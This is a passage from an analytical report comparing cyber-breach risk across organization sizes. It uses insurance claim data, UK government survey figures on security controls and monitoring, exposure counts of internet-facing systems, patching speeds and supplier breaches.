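*ratio of severe losses = ratio of incident rates × ratio of the chances that an incident is severe*

Chubb publishes both the number of claims per 100 policies and the average cost per claim, so its data alone are enough to calculate the average cost per policy. In the United States in 2025, companies with under $100 million in revenue had 1.39 claims per 100 policies, at an average of $142,000 per claim. Companies with at least $1 billion in revenue had 9.95 claims per 100 policies, at an average of $4.4 million. The average yearly cost per policy was therefore about $2,000 for the smaller companies and $441,000 for the larger ones, or about 220 times as much.

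That ratio changes quickly. It was about 130 in 2024, because large companies had more claims but a much lower average cost. The average large claim in 2025 was 586% higher than in 2021 (Insurance Journal, 2026).

Estimating how often a company has a severe loss requires the range of losses, not just the average. Cyentia's median and 95th percentile for similar revenue groups provide that range. The table combines these figures with Chubb's 2025 claim rates for a company with $20 million in revenue and one with $2 billion.

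| | $20 million company | $2 billion company | Large ÷ small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims per 100 companies per year | 1.39 | 9.95 | 7.2 |
| Chance that a claim costs at least $5 million | 9% | 32% | 3.5 |
| **Yearly chance of losing $5 million** | **0.13%** | **3.2%** | **25** |
| Chance that a claim costs at least 5% of revenue | 30% | 3.1% | 0.10 |
| **Yearly chance of losing 5% of revenue** | **0.42%** | **0.31%** | **0.73** |
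| Chance that a claim costs at least 20% of revenue | 11% | 0.6% | 0.05 |
| **Yearly chance of losing 20% of revenue** | **0.15%** | **0.06%** | **0.39** |

Although the small company is far less likely to lose $5 million, it is more than twice as likely as the large one to lose a fifth of its revenue.

The calculation assumes that losses follow a lognormal distribution, meaning their logarithms form a bell curve. Cyentia's losses have an extra bump at the low end, mostly from accidental disclosures, but that should matter little for severe losses. The calculation also treats each company as typical of its revenue group and assumes that no company has two claims in a year.

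The weakest assumption is that Chubb's claims are as costly as the incidents in Cyentia's public records. Cyentia's figures imply that 9% of small companies' incidents cost at least $5 million, but in NetDiligence's study only 0.7% of smaller companies' claims did. Using NetDiligence's shares for both groups would make the large company about 230 times as likely as the small one to lose $5 million in a year, instead of 25 times. All the yearly chances for the small company are therefore probably too high, including its chances of losing 5% or 20% of its revenue.

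The large company is more likely than the small one to lose 5% of its revenue only if it has more than about ten times as many incidents. Chubb's ratio of US claim rates was 12.5 in 2024 and 7.2 in 2025, so the large company is more likely to have such a loss under the 2024 ratio but less likely under the 2025 ratio. The survey ratios of two to four would make the small company about 2.5 to 5 times as likely as the large one to lose that much. In Cyentia's public records, companies in the large company's revenue tier have about 15 times as many incidents per firm as those in the small company's tier. That ratio would make the large company about 1.5 times as likely to have such a loss, although disclosure bias probably inflates it.

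Chubb's figures for other regions vary even more. In Europe and the UK, companies with at least $500 million in revenue had 1.75 claims per 100 policies in 2025, slightly more than the 1.58 for companies with up to $10 million. In Australia and New Zealand, the larger companies had 14.22 claims per 100 policies, about 49 times as many as the 0.29 for the smaller ones.

Chubb attributes the low European rate for large companies mostly to the absence of lawsuits by outsiders. Some US claims don't involve an intruder. In one, law firms made thousands of demands against a company because its website shared visitors' data with other firms through tracking software, and the company settled for about $6.5 million. Lawsuits like this raise large US companies' claim rates, making them a poor guide to how often attackers get in. Large companies' higher deductibles lower their claim rates.

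## Checking whether larger organizations defend themselves better

Larger organizations have more security measures than smaller ones and are more likely to have rehearsed them. They can also afford to watch their networks around the clock, which takes about ten people even at a small organization. But these advantages don't guarantee fewer breaches. In a UK panel of medium and large organizations, 68% of the best prepared reported an incident, compared with 35% of the least prepared. Insurance data suggest that good controls lower the risk, but perhaps not enough to offset a large organization's greater exposure.

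An organization can have many controls without noticing intruders any sooner, so it's worth checking separately whether larger organizations have more defences, whether they detect and contain breaches faster, and whether either lowers their breach rate.

### Controls by size

DSIT finds a large gap between the smallest and largest businesses on almost every measure.

| Measure | 1–9 employees | 50–249 | 250 or more | Largest ÷ smallest |
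|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff training in the past year | 14% | 54% | 84% | 6.0 |
| Formal incident response plan | 21% | 57% | 76% | 3.6 |
| Written security policy | 31% | 75% | 89% | 2.9 |
| Continuity plan that covers cyber attacks | 29% | 73% | 85% | 2.9 |
| Board member responsible for security | 29% | 52% | 68% | 2.3 |
| Two-factor authentication | 43% | 79% | 90% | 2.1 |

Monitoring is also more common in larger businesses. Among large businesses, 91% use monitoring tools or track what users do, compared with 80% of medium businesses and 48% of all businesses.

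The gap is much smaller for basic protections. Backups are almost as common among businesses in general (88%) as among large ones (90%), and the figures for up-to-date malware protection are 81% and 93%. A small firm can get both with software it would probably buy anyway, whereas training and planning take staff time that a firm of six may not be able to spare.

Some of the gap reflects differences in formality more than in protection. Four people who share an office don't need a written plan to know whom to call when the computers stop working. DSIT also points out that some businesses have no formal board, which lowers the figure for board responsibility.

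Some large businesses also have gaps in their defenses. Among large businesses, 70% have technical controls in all five areas that Cyber Essentials, a government-backed certification scheme, treats as basic protection, compared with 24% of all businesses.

There is less evidence on whether controls keep improving above 250 employees. The UK government's *Cyber security longitudinal survey* (2024), based on repeated interviews with the same medium and large organizations, found that 79% of businesses with 500 or more employees had all five sets of controls, compared with 62% of all the businesses it covered.

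The World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* compares employers with more than 100,000 staff to those with 1,000 or fewer. In response to geopolitical tensions, 70% of the largest employers and 30% of the small ones had increased their focus on intelligence about state-backed attackers. The largest were also more likely to have increased their contact with government agencies or groups that share information about attacks (49% compared with 26%).

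These figures measure changes, so a company that already had a strong intelligence team and left it alone would not count. They may also reflect exposure as much as maturity, since a company with offices in 60 countries has more reason to worry about foreign governments.

### Staff and budgets

Few small firms have a security specialist. When DSIT asked to speak to whoever was most responsible for security, that person had a specific IT role in only 3% of micro businesses. In large businesses, it was an IT director in 26% of cases and an IT manager, technician or administrator in another 13%. (These figures describe who answered the survey, so they understate how many large businesses employ such people.)

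Medium-sized businesses are in between. According to the UK government's *Cyber security longitudinal survey* (2025), they often leave security to one employee, a small team or an outside company.

Large businesses were also more likely to have increased their security budget by more than inflation in the past year (52%, compared with 34% of medium businesses), according to the UK government's *Cyber security longitudinal survey* (2026). Among medium businesses, 23% found security spending harder to justify than other spending, compared with 15% of large ones.

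One example from the interviews gives a rough idea of spending per employee, which a growing budget doesn't show. A medium-sized accountancy firm had spent £300,000 on five-year contracts for monitoring, firewalls and antivirus software. If that covers the full five years, it comes to £60,000 a year. A medium-sized firm has 50 to 249 employees, so that is about £240 to £1,200 per employee per year.

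At £240 per employee, a company with 20,000 employees would have £4.8 million a year, enough for a security department. A firm with nine employees would have £2,160, which might pay for a few days of a consultant's time. Equal spending per head doesn't buy equal protection, because many security costs are fixed and a small firm has fewer people to spread them over.

### A security score that dips in the middle

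*Cyberattacks and Firm Size*, from the US Treasury's Office of Financial Research, seems to contradict the idea that preparedness rises steadily with size. It uses March 2025 scores from CyberCube, which rates firms' cyber risk for insurers and others. The scores cover thousands of companies in eight sectors. The paper groups these companies by revenue and plots each group's average score.

Exposure to attack rises with revenue in every sector and is especially high in finance. In most sectors, very small firms have fairly good security scores, firms with $1 million to $10 million in revenue have the worst, and the largest firms have the best.

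The Office of Financial Research calls the firms at the bottom of the U mid-size, but most other sources would call them small. At $200,000 of revenue per employee, they would have between five and 50 employees. DSIT's survey shows no dip in that range. Small businesses (10 to 49 employees) score higher than micro businesses on training (33% against 14%), written policies (52% against 31%) and board responsibility (37% against 29%).

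The likely explanation is that CyberCube's score combines how well prepared a firm is with how susceptible it is to attack. A firm that criminals rarely bother with can get a good score despite weak defences. The Office of Financial Research makes this point about the smallest firms, which hold too little data to be worth much ransom. An invented example shows how a U can appear even though preparedness rises throughout:

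| Yearly revenue | Preparedness | Susceptibility | Preparedness minus susceptibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500,000 | 30 | 10 | 20 |
| $5 million | 40 | 35 | 5 |
| $5 billion | 90 | 60 | 30 |

CyberCube's real formula is surely more complicated than a subtraction, but any score that mixes the two could behave this way.

The scores also come from a model rather than direct observation of each firm. If the model uses revenue to estimate exposure, some of the rise in exposure with revenue is built in. Insurers can use the scores to set prices, because a price should depend on both defences and the chance of an attack. The scores are weaker evidence about defences alone, and can't show whether better defences lead to fewer attacks, because susceptibility to attack is already part of the score.

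The analysis is still useful as a warning about firms whose security hasn't kept up with their growth. A firm with $5 million in revenue can pay a large enough ransom to be worth attacking, but it may still leave its security to whichever employee knows the most about computers.

### How long breaches go unnoticed

Average detection times are usually long. *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026), an IBM article about its latest breach study, converts the average breach cost of $4.99 million into $1,100 an hour. Dividing the two gives about 4,500 hours, or roughly 190 days. IBM doesn't explain the conversion, but it probably spread the cost over the time from the break-in to containment.

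IBM doesn't split its headline figures by organization size, and a simple split could mislead because average detection time includes only breaches that someone eventually detected. Suppose a company finds ten breaches in a year, each after five days. It then buys better monitoring and finds two more intruders who have been in the network for 300 days. Its average detection time rises from five days to 54, even though it has become better at detecting breaches. Likewise, a small firm could have a low average because it never finds the intruders who stay hidden longest.

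Detection time also depends on the type of attack. Ransomware gangs reveal themselves when they demand payment, so a short detection time may reflect when the gang made its demand rather than how well the victim monitors its systems. If small firms' known breaches are mostly ransomware, as Verizon's data suggest, their detection times could look short for that reason alone.

Readiness to respond to incidents is a more informative measure. In the UK government's 2026 panel, 84% of large businesses and 67% of medium ones had incident response plans. Of the businesses with procedures for handling incidents, 65% of the large ones had tested them in the past year, compared with 45% of the medium ones. Multiplying these figures suggests that about 55% of large businesses and 30% of medium ones have a recently tested plan, a wider gap than for having a plan at all.

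Yet among businesses that had an incident, 30% of large ones reported a bad outcome, such as a hijacked account or damaged equipment, compared with 20% of medium ones. One might expect the opposite if large businesses contained attacks better.

The UK government suggests this is because large businesses face more sophisticated attacks or are more aware of the consequences. They may also have more incidents, and a business is counted if even one causes harm. If every incident had the same chance of causing harm, large businesses would need about 1.6 times as many incidents as medium ones to produce the gap between 20% and 30%. That is plausible, so these figures don't show whether large businesses are better or worse at containing attacks.

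Faster response seems to save money. Breaches cost IBM's participants $1.93 million less on average if they used AI and automation extensively in their security than if they used none. This is evidence that the technology helps contain breaches, but not that it helps prevent them. Organizations that use it may be better run in other ways, which would exaggerate its effect. But they are probably also larger, and IBM's earlier figures show that breaches cost larger organizations more, which would make the technology look less useful than it is.

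### What round-the-clock monitoring takes

Attackers can break in at any hour, so many large organizations run a security operations centre, a team that watches the network day and night. Software collects records of logins, running programs and network connections across the organization and flags anything unusual. An analyst then decides whether each alert matters, since a login from Brazil at 3 a.m. might be an employee on holiday or someone who stole the employee's password.

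If it looks like a thief, the analyst disables the account and disconnects the affected computer from the network. A more experienced colleague works out how the intruder got in and what else they reached. Speed matters because an intruder with one password will usually look for others, and it is much easier to remove an intruder from one laptop than from 500 servers.

Keeping one analyst on duty at all times takes just over five full-time employees. A year has 8,760 hours, and someone who works 40 hours a week is nominally available for 2,080 of them. Subtracting 25 days of leave, eight public holidays, five days of illness and five of training leaves 1,736 hours.

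*staff needed for one post = 8,760 ÷ 1,736 = 5.05*

Adding a half-hour handover at each of three daily shift changes raises this to about 5.4 people. One analyst can't investigate a serious alert and keep watching for others, so a more realistic minimum is two per shift. That takes 10.7 people, rounded up to 11, not counting a manager or the engineers who maintain the software.

The next table shows how heavy that minimum is for organizations of different sizes, assuming that each analyst costs £60,000 a year.

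| Employees | Analysts as a share of staff | Yearly cost per employee |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 22% | £13,200 |
| 250 | 4.4% | £2,640 |
| 1,000 | 1.1% | £660 |
| 20,000 | 0.06% | £33 |

A company with 20,000 employees would have many more alerts to check and would need a bigger team, but even ten times as many analysts would make up only about half a percent of its staff. A firm with 250 employees can hardly justify the minimum number of analysts.

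A smaller firm usually has one IT employee instead, who works about a fifth of the hours in a year. An intruder who gets in at 6 p.m. on a Friday has 63 hours before the employee returns at 9 a.m. on Monday.

Small firms can narrow this gap by paying a provider that watches many customers' networks at once. If a team of 11 serves 50 firms, each firm pays for about a fifth of an analyst. Interviewees with small teams told DSIT that a major advantage of these providers was cover outside working hours. Medium (70%) and small businesses (64%) are more likely to use an outside security provider of any kind than micro (44%) and large ones (42%). DSIT suggests that large businesses rely more on their own experts and that micro businesses may not be able to afford specialists.

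A survey that counted only a firm's own security staff would underestimate the defenses of the many small and medium-sized firms that use outside providers. Compared with an in-house team, though, an outside provider knows less about what is normal for each customer, and it may have to call someone at night for permission before it shuts down an important server.

### Why better-prepared organizations report more incidents

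The UK government's 2024 edition sorts organizations into five groups by the protective measures they use. Some groups rely more on technical measures and others on governance (policies, plans and oversight). Readers can use the published counts to calculate how many organizations in each group had an incident in the year before their first interview, and how many had one with a material outcome, such as lost money or data.

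| Group | Average number of measures | Had an incident | Had one with an outcome | Share of those with an incident that had an outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low preparation | 4 | 35% | 11% | 31% |
| Mainly technical | 9 | 53% | 20% | 37% |
| Mainly governance | 11 | 49% | 16% | 33% |
| Mostly prepared | 15 | 59% | 22% | 38% |
| High preparation | 19 | 68% | 25% | 37% |

The best-prepared organizations were about twice as likely as the least prepared to report an incident, and about twice as likely to report one with a harmful outcome. Among organizations that reported an incident, the share with a harmful outcome varied little with preparation, from 31% to 38%, and the 31% comes from only 16 organizations.

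The best-prepared organizations probably report more breaches because they are larger and have more to attack, not because security measures cause breaches. Woods and Böhme warn about this kind of misleading correlation. The best-prepared organizations are also more likely to notice an incident.

The panel provides good evidence for a third explanation, that incidents lead organizations to prepare. Among highly prepared organizations, 71% of those that had an incident were still highly prepared at the next interview, compared with 51% of those that had none.

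The 2026 edition shows the same effect for individual controls. For each control, the UK government divides the share of organizations without it that later gained it by the share of organizations with it that later lost it. For the full set of five basic controls, the ratio was 1.1 among organizations that had no incident before the first interview and 2.5 among those that had a harmful one. For response plans, the ratios were 1.1 and 2.8.

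It's harder to tell whether the new controls helped. Of the organizations with a harmful incident before the first interview, 57% had another before the second, compared with 16% of those that began without an incident. Whatever made the first group vulnerable evidently persisted, and their size and exposure are obvious possible causes.

The number of organizations with a harmful incident barely changed between the interviews, from 475 to 472. The UK government sees a possible sign of improvement in the 34% of organizations that went from a harmful incident to a harmless one, but 30% of those with a harmless incident went the other way. We would expect luck to produce movement in both directions. The controls may still have prevented an increase, since attacks may have become more frequent or more effective over that time.

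### Do controls lower the breach rate?

A fair test would compare organizations of similar size and exposure, some of which had a particular security control before the year began and some of which didn't. Insurers and brokers have some of the data for this, because they ask customers about their controls and later see who makes a claim.

The broker Marsh McLennan has published the best-known studies of this kind. Its *Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments* matched insurance claims with organizations' answers to hundreds of questions about their security. The strongest result was for automated hardening, the use of software to apply secure settings to every server and computer. Organizations that did this were nearly six times less likely to have an incident, according to Insurance Business' *Key controls linked to decreased risk of cyber incidents*.

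A sixfold reduction from one control is hard to believe. An organization that automatically configures all its servers has to know which servers it has, and it probably also employs capable engineers and replaces old software. Some of the reduction attributed to hardening may be due to these other factors.

The results in Marsh McLennan's *Incident response planning emerges as a key cybersecurity control* (2025) are more modest:

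- Organizations that regularly rehearse their response to a breach are 13% less likely to have a material cyber event.
- Each increase of 25 percentage points in the share of computers with endpoint detection and response (software that watches for suspicious behaviour and can isolate a computer) goes with a 10% lower likelihood of a breach.
- Two-factor authentication that resists phishing goes with a 9% lower likelihood of a breach than other kinds.

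The result for rehearsals is the strangest, since a rehearsal doesn't keep attackers out. Marsh McLennan attributes it to the good habits that planning encourages. Well-run organizations may also be more likely both to rehearse and to have fewer breaches. Or rehearsed teams may stop some intrusions before they cost enough to lead to a claim, which would be a real benefit, but from better containment rather than fewer break-ins.

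These figures allow a rough estimate of how much difference controls could make. Going from no endpoint detection to full coverage takes four steps of 25 points, which would lower the risk by about 34% (1 − 0.9⁴). Adding the other two effects gives:

*remaining risk = 0.66 × 0.87 × 0.91 = 0.52*

An organization with all three controls would have about half the risk of one with none if the effects were causal and independent. They are probably neither, since organizations with one control tend to have the others.

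Halving the risk is worthwhile, but it isn't enough to cancel the size gap. In the UK survey, large businesses were about 3.7 times as likely as businesses in general to be victims of non-phishing crime. If every large business had all three controls and no other business had any, then without those controls large businesses would have been about seven times as likely as businesses in general to be victims.

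These insurance studies could overstate or understate how well controls work, because general competence makes controls look more effective than they are and exposure makes them look less effective. Customers also assess themselves, and may be tempted to give the answers a broker or insurer wants to hear. Still, the direction of the results is believable and matches Kamiya and colleagues' result for board risk committees.

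DSIT's latest survey offers one more hint that defences work. The share of information and communication businesses that suffered a cyber crime fell from 43% to 22% in a year, while the share reporting any breach or attack stayed about the same (69%, then 63%). DSIT takes this as a possible sign of stronger defences, because the attacks continued but fewer became crimes. The latest sample included only 81 such businesses, so some of the fall could be chance.

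### Having a control and having it work

Most surveys record whether an organization has a control, but the insurance results suggest that coverage and quality matter too. A company with endpoint detection on 25% of its laptops and one with it on all of them could both report having it, but by Marsh McLennan's figures the second would have about 27% less risk.

Two-factor authentication has the same problem. DSIT counts a business as using it if the business requires a second factor for any part of its network or any application. One medium-sized business in DSIT's interviews had just adopted a customer database that didn't support two-factor authentication, even though an employee had pointed this out beforehand. The business could still have been counted if it required a second factor for email.

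The type of second factor also matters. A criminal can build a fake login page, collect the password and one-time code the victim types, and use both on the real site within seconds. A physical security key prevents this because it responds only to the real site's address. A survey that records only whether an organization uses two-factor authentication would treat one-time codes and security keys as equivalent.

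Training is the control with the largest gap between micro and large businesses, with 14% of micro businesses and 84% of large ones having trained their staff. Its effect is also among the hardest to judge. Interviewees told the UK government that employees had clicked on phishing links and given away their passwords despite having been trained. Training may still help, since untrained employees might have done so more often, but the gap in training does not make large businesses six times as well protected as micro businesses.

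Controls also lapse, so a company's answer from two years ago is a poor guide to its defences today. Only 65% of highly prepared organizations in the UK government's 2024 edition were still in that group at their next interview. Another 21% had slipped to the next group down, which uses four fewer measures on average. One business said it had become less resilient after buying a company with weaker security. Some of the apparent losses may just reflect confusion, because many organizations seemed unsure which security standards they followed, but that would also make old answers unreliable.

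Gaps in coverage are a particular problem for large organizations. Suppose every employee has one account, and a firm with 20 employees protects 90% of its accounts with a second factor while a company with 20,000 protects 99%. The small firm has two unprotected accounts and the large company has 200. The large company has applied the control much more thoroughly, but an attacker still has 100 times as many unprotected accounts to try there.

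## Measuring the exposure that comes with size

A larger organization gives attackers more systems, accounts and suppliers to try. Large organizations keep each internet-facing system in better condition on average, but not by enough to offset having more of them. The share of systems with a severe flaw is two or three times lower at the largest companies than at the smallest, while the number of systems can be hundreds of times higher. Large organizations also take at least as long as small ones to fix the flaws they find.

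Exposure to suppliers is less clearly related to size. In Verizon's data, third parties are involved in 55% of small organizations' breaches, a slightly higher share than for breaches overall.

### Internet-facing systems

Outsiders can count a company's internet-facing systems by scanning the internet, noting which addresses respond and working out who owns them. RiskRecon (2023), a company that rates other firms' security from the outside, found that 45% of the companies it studied had 10 or fewer such systems, while 1% had more than 5,000.

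Intruder (2026), which sells scanning software, found that organizations with more than 5,000 employees had over twice as many internet-facing assets as those with 1,000 to 5,000, and almost 35 times as many as those with 51 to 250. Positive Technologies' *External attack surface in the AI era* reports nearly 1,700 such assets for the largest group, which implies about 50 for the group with 51 to 250.

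Intruder concludes that the risks and difficulties of managing these assets grow disproportionately, but the number of assets seems to grow more slowly than headcount. If the average organization in the smallest group has 150 employees, 35 times as many would be 5,250, barely above the minimum for the largest group. The average there is surely higher, so the largest organizations probably have fewer internet-facing assets per employee. (Intruder may scan only part of the network at its biggest customers, which would make the growth look slower than it is.)

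Larger companies also have a lower density of severe flaws. In 2019 the Cyentia Institute and RiskRecon studied 18,000 organizations with more than 5 million internet-facing systems. *Study Exposes Breadth of Cyber Risk* (Zurier, 2019) gives the rate of high or critical exposure as 4.6% for organizations with fewer than 10 employees and 1.8% for those with more than 100,000. These are almost certainly shares of systems, not of companies as the article says, because a company with thousands of systems is very likely to have at least one with a severe flaw. The Cyentia Institute's *Internet Risk Surface Report* likewise finds about twice the rate of flaws at smaller firms, and much more variation among them.

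That variation makes size a poor guide to any particular company. In the Cyentia Institute's *Navigating the Internet Risk Surface*, which covers hundreds of thousands of organizations, the best and worst performers had nearly the same distribution of system counts, yet the worst typically had 360 times as many serious flaws on their most valuable systems. Comparing extremes exaggerates the contrast, but the condition of a company's systems evidently depends far more on how well it runs them than on how many it has.

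### Fewer flaws per system, more in total

The number of flawed systems is the number of systems multiplied by the share with a flaw, so it rises whenever the number of systems grows faster than the share falls. The next table applies the 2019 rates to two hypothetical companies. The small one has 22 internet-facing systems, the number at a typical firm according to RiskRecon's *Definitive Study on Internet Risk Surface Exposes Third-Party Risk*.

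| | Small firm | Large company |
|---|---|---|
| Internet-facing systems | 22 | 10,000 |
| Share with a severe flaw | 4.6% | 1.8% |
| Systems with a severe flaw | 1 | 180 |
| Chance that an attacker who tries 20 random systems finds a flaw | 61% | 30% |
| Chance that an attacker who tries every system finds a flaw | 65% | Over 99.9% |

The last two rows use the formula 1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*, where *q* is the share of systems with a flaw and *n* is the number the attacker tries. An attacker who tries only a few systems is more likely to find a flaw at the small firm, while one who tries every system is more likely to find one at the large company. The second case is more realistic for systems on the open internet, because scanning is automatic and takes little effort.

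To lower its chance of having at least one severely flawed system to 65%, the large company could have a severe flaw in only about one system in 10,000, a rate more than 400 times lower than the small firm's. In Zurier's article, Wade Baker, the Cyentia Institute's founder, similarly points out that a company with 10,000 systems that reduces its exposure to 1% still has 100 exposed systems, and a hacker needs only one. Trend Micro's *Intercepting Impact* (2024) reports a single modelled risk score, which is highest for the largest companies. A score of this kind can hide the difference between exposure per system and total exposure.

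One weak system leads to a serious breach only if an attacker can get from it to something valuable. Breaking into a forgotten web server that holds old press releases and has no connection to the internal network would embarrass the company at most. If the same server also stored an administrator's password, the break-in could let the attacker take over the company's whole network.

Suppose that each of the large company's 180 flawed systems has a 1% chance per year of letting an attacker in, and that an intruder then has a chance *s* of taking over a key administrative account:

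*yearly chance of losing a key account = 1 − (1 − 0.01 × s)^180*

Lowering *s* from 80% to 5% cuts the yearly chance from 76% to 9%. To get the same result with *s* at 80%, the company would have to cut its flawed systems from 180 to about 11. For an organization with thousands of systems, making it hard to move between them may be more practical than finding every weak one.

### Accounts and permissions

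The number of accounts should grow at least as fast as headcount, because nearly every employee needs one. Organizations also create accounts for contractors, suppliers and software that logs in to other software, and they don't always delete the accounts of people who leave. A company can count accounts from its central directory, but outsiders can't, so there is much less evidence about accounts than about internet-facing systems.

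Verizon found that at the median organization, 4% of such accounts had a password that had appeared in an earlier breach, and about 6% shared a password with another account. If the 4% applied independently to every account, a firm with 10 accounts would have a 34% chance of at least one breached password. A firm with 50 would have an 87% chance, and a firm with 200 would almost certainly have one. Beyond a few hundred accounts, then, growth hardly changes whether an attacker can find a bad password, and what the account with that password can reach matters more.

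Permissions determine how an attacker can get from one account to another, and they could grow faster than headcount. Twenty accounts have 190 possible pairs, while 20,000 accounts have about 200 million. Most pairs have no connection, but nobody can check so many by hand, and the dangerous connections often run through several accounts. For example, a junior employee's account might have permission to change the settings of a shared server. If an administrator logs in to that server, an attacker using the junior account can steal the administrator's credentials, even though nobody gave the junior employee administrative rights.

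Security teams look for these routes with an attack graph, a map of which accounts and machines can control which others. Software traces the paths from ordinary accounts to the most powerful ones. In Verizon's analysis of such maps, 16% of organizations had about 80% exposure, meaning an attacker with a low-level foothold had at least an 80% chance of compromising a key administrative account or piece of infrastructure.

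Verizon doesn't split this figure by size, and it could be higher for either large or small organizations. A large company has more routes, but it is more likely to employ someone who looks for them. In a firm of 12 people, everyone may have administrator rights because that was the easiest way to set up the computers, so the attacker doesn't need a route.

### Old software and the pace of repair

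Researchers and criminals keep finding flaws in the software that systems run, so the work of fixing them grows with the number of systems and the variety of software. The Cyentia Institute's *Prioritization to Prediction* (2019) measured how quickly nearly 300 customers of Kenna Security fixed more than 2 billion flaws. Kenna's software tracks flaws that haven't been patched.

| Employees | Days to fix half of flaws with a known exploit | Days to fix half of flaws without one |
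|---|---|---|
| Up to 500 | 56 | 70 |
| 500–5,000 | 60 | 81 |
| More than 5,000 | 64 | 117 |

Large organizations were slower to fix flaws, but mostly the less urgent ones. In these figures, the gap is eight days for flaws with known exploits and 47 days for the rest, although the Cyentia Institute describes the trend as even more apparent for flaws with known exploits. Large organizations seem to put off the repairs that matter least, which is a sensible way to use limited staff.

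The mix of software may also explain some of the gap. Customers fixed half of the flaws in Microsoft products within 37 days but took about 15 times as long for products from Oracle, HP and IBM. If large companies use more of those products, they would look slower even with equally capable staff.

The study also measured the share of its open flaws that each organization closed in an average month. The typical organization closed about one in ten, whether it had hundreds of open flaws or millions. A Cyentia Institute article summarizes this result as "complexity trumps capacity", meaning that the extra work in a large network uses up the extra resources.

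An organization's backlog settles at the level where repairs keep pace with new flaws:

*open flaws = new flaws per month ÷ share fixed per month*

A company that finds 100 new flaws a month and closes a tenth of its open flaws each month would have a steady backlog of 1,000. A company that finds 10,000 a month and closes the same share would have a backlog of 100,000, even though it would close 100 times as many flaws each month.

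Organizations vary more than the one-in-ten rule suggests. The number of open flaws explains 93% of the variation in the number closed, but only on a logarithmic scale that runs from tens to millions, where a twofold difference in speed hardly shows. The 50 or so best performers, chosen for fixing flaws both quickly and thoroughly, closed almost one in four a month. Large organizations can perform this well, but only about an eighth of those in the sample did, compared with a fifth of the small ones.

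All of these organizations had bought software to manage their security flaws, so the small ones were probably much better organized than a typical small firm. The comparison is therefore better evidence that large organizations struggle with complexity than that small firms generally patch quickly.

In Intruder's customer data, the time to fix problems peaks at 56 days for organizations with 5,000 to 10,000 employees, then falls among larger ones. Organizations at the peak may have outgrown the habits of a small firm without yet having a large firm's security department. The Kenna study couldn't have shown such a peak because it grouped together all organizations with more than 5,000 employees.

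More recent figures from Verizon cover over 13,000 organizations but don't split them by size. They track flaws in the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) list of flaws that attackers are known to have used. In 2025, organizations fully fixed 26% of the listed flaws they found, down from 38% the year before. The median time to a full fix rose from 32 days to 43. The median organization had 16 listed flaws to deal with, up from 11.

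"Fully fixed" is a harder standard for a large organization, because every copy of the flawed software must be patched. Suppose each copy has an independent 99% chance of being patched. An organization with five copies then has a 95% chance of fixing them all, while one with 500 copies has less than a 1% chance. A large company could therefore score badly on this measure while patching more thoroughly than a small firm that scores well. The measure is still useful, because an attacker may need only one unpatched copy.

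Old flaws tend to remain in the leftover copies. In Verizon's data, 26% of organizations still had flaws from 2021 that let an intruder gain higher permissions, and 11% had some from 2018. Of the listed flaws that attackers exploit almost every day, 80% date from before 2024. Old software probably accumulates with an organization's age as well as its size. A bank that has run the same payment system for 25 years may have no safe way to update the underlying server, whereas a new company of the same size could have started with cloud services.

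### Suppliers

The simplest measure of supplier exposure is the number of suppliers a company monitors. In RiskRecon's *Balancing Third-Party Risk* (2024), 53% of firms tracked 49 or fewer third parties, and only 5% tracked 100 or more. Counts of internet-facing systems vary much more, from under 10 to over 5,000. Supplier counts may therefore grow more slowly than companies do, but these figures leave out suppliers that a company uses but doesn't track, and a large company probably has more of those.

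Counting suppliers also doesn't measure how much a company depends on each one. A dental practice might keep its appointments, X-rays and accounts with three suppliers and have almost nothing on its own computers. In the 2019 study by RiskRecon and the Cyentia Institute, 65% of internet-facing systems ran on someone else's infrastructure. Organizations were three times as likely to have severe flaws in valuable systems hosted elsewhere as in those they hosted themselves.

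Verizon found third-party involvement in 48% of all breaches, up from 30% the year before. It counts three kinds of case:

- The attacker uses a flaw or a hidden back door in a supplier's product to enter the victim's own network.
- The attacker steals the victim's data from a supplier that stores it.
- The attacker breaks into a supplier and uses its connection or credentials to reach the victim.

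A single attack can combine these. In 2025, attackers stole digital keys from Salesloft Drift, an add-on for the customer database service Salesforce. The keys let the add-on read its customers' Salesforce data, so the attackers could read that data too, without needing a flaw in the victims' own systems.

The 48% covers victims of every size, including the many whose size Verizon doesn't know. For small organizations the figure is 55%, and Verizon gives none for large ones. The figure varies much more by region, from 43% in Northern America to 74% in Latin America and the Caribbean, so the seven-point difference isn't good evidence that small organizations are more exposed. But the 55% is evidence against treating suppliers as mainly a large-company problem.

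The first kind of case includes any unpatched flaw in a product that the victim bought, such as a firewall, so some of these breaches are failures of the victim's patching as much as of the supplier's security. However, exploited flaws were the known way in for only 26% of small organizations' breaches. Even if all of those count as third-party breaches, at least another 29% of breaches must come from other links to suppliers or from flaws that nobody recorded as the way in.

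One breached supplier can also create many small victims at once. If a company that hosts records for 2,000 dental practices loses all its data, up to 2,000 small organizations have a third-party breach, regardless of their own defences.

Suppliers can be slow to fix their own weaknesses, too. In Verizon's data from inside suppliers' cloud accounts, half of the problems with missing or badly configured two-factor authentication were gone within about a month. For weak passwords and excessive permissions, it took almost eight months for half of the problems to be gone. A large customer may be able to make faster repairs a condition of its contract, but a firm that pays £40 a month for booking software can't.

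### Acquired companies

Buying another company adds its employees, systems, suppliers and old software all at once. The buyer may have two email systems and two sets of administrators until it retires the duplicates, so its exposure can grow faster than its headcount. Attackers may also already be inside the acquired systems. Marriott bought the hotel group Starwood in 2016 and discovered two years later that attackers had been in Starwood's guest reservation system since 2014.

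A merger raises the breach rate per organization even if it makes nobody less secure. Suppose two companies each have a 5% chance of a breach in a year. After they merge, the combined company has a chance of 1 − 0.95², or 9.75%. The expected number of breaches hasn't changed, but they now fall on one organization instead of two. Many large organizations grew by buying others, so part of their higher breach rate must come from combining risks in this way.

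To find out whether mergers cause additional breaches, researchers would have to compare the merged company with the two earlier companies combined, rather than with the buyer alone. They would also have to separate new break-ins from old ones that the buyer found while inspecting its purchase. Mergers could plausibly cause additional breaches, because connecting the two networks lets an intruder in one reach the other.

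### How attackers get in, by company size

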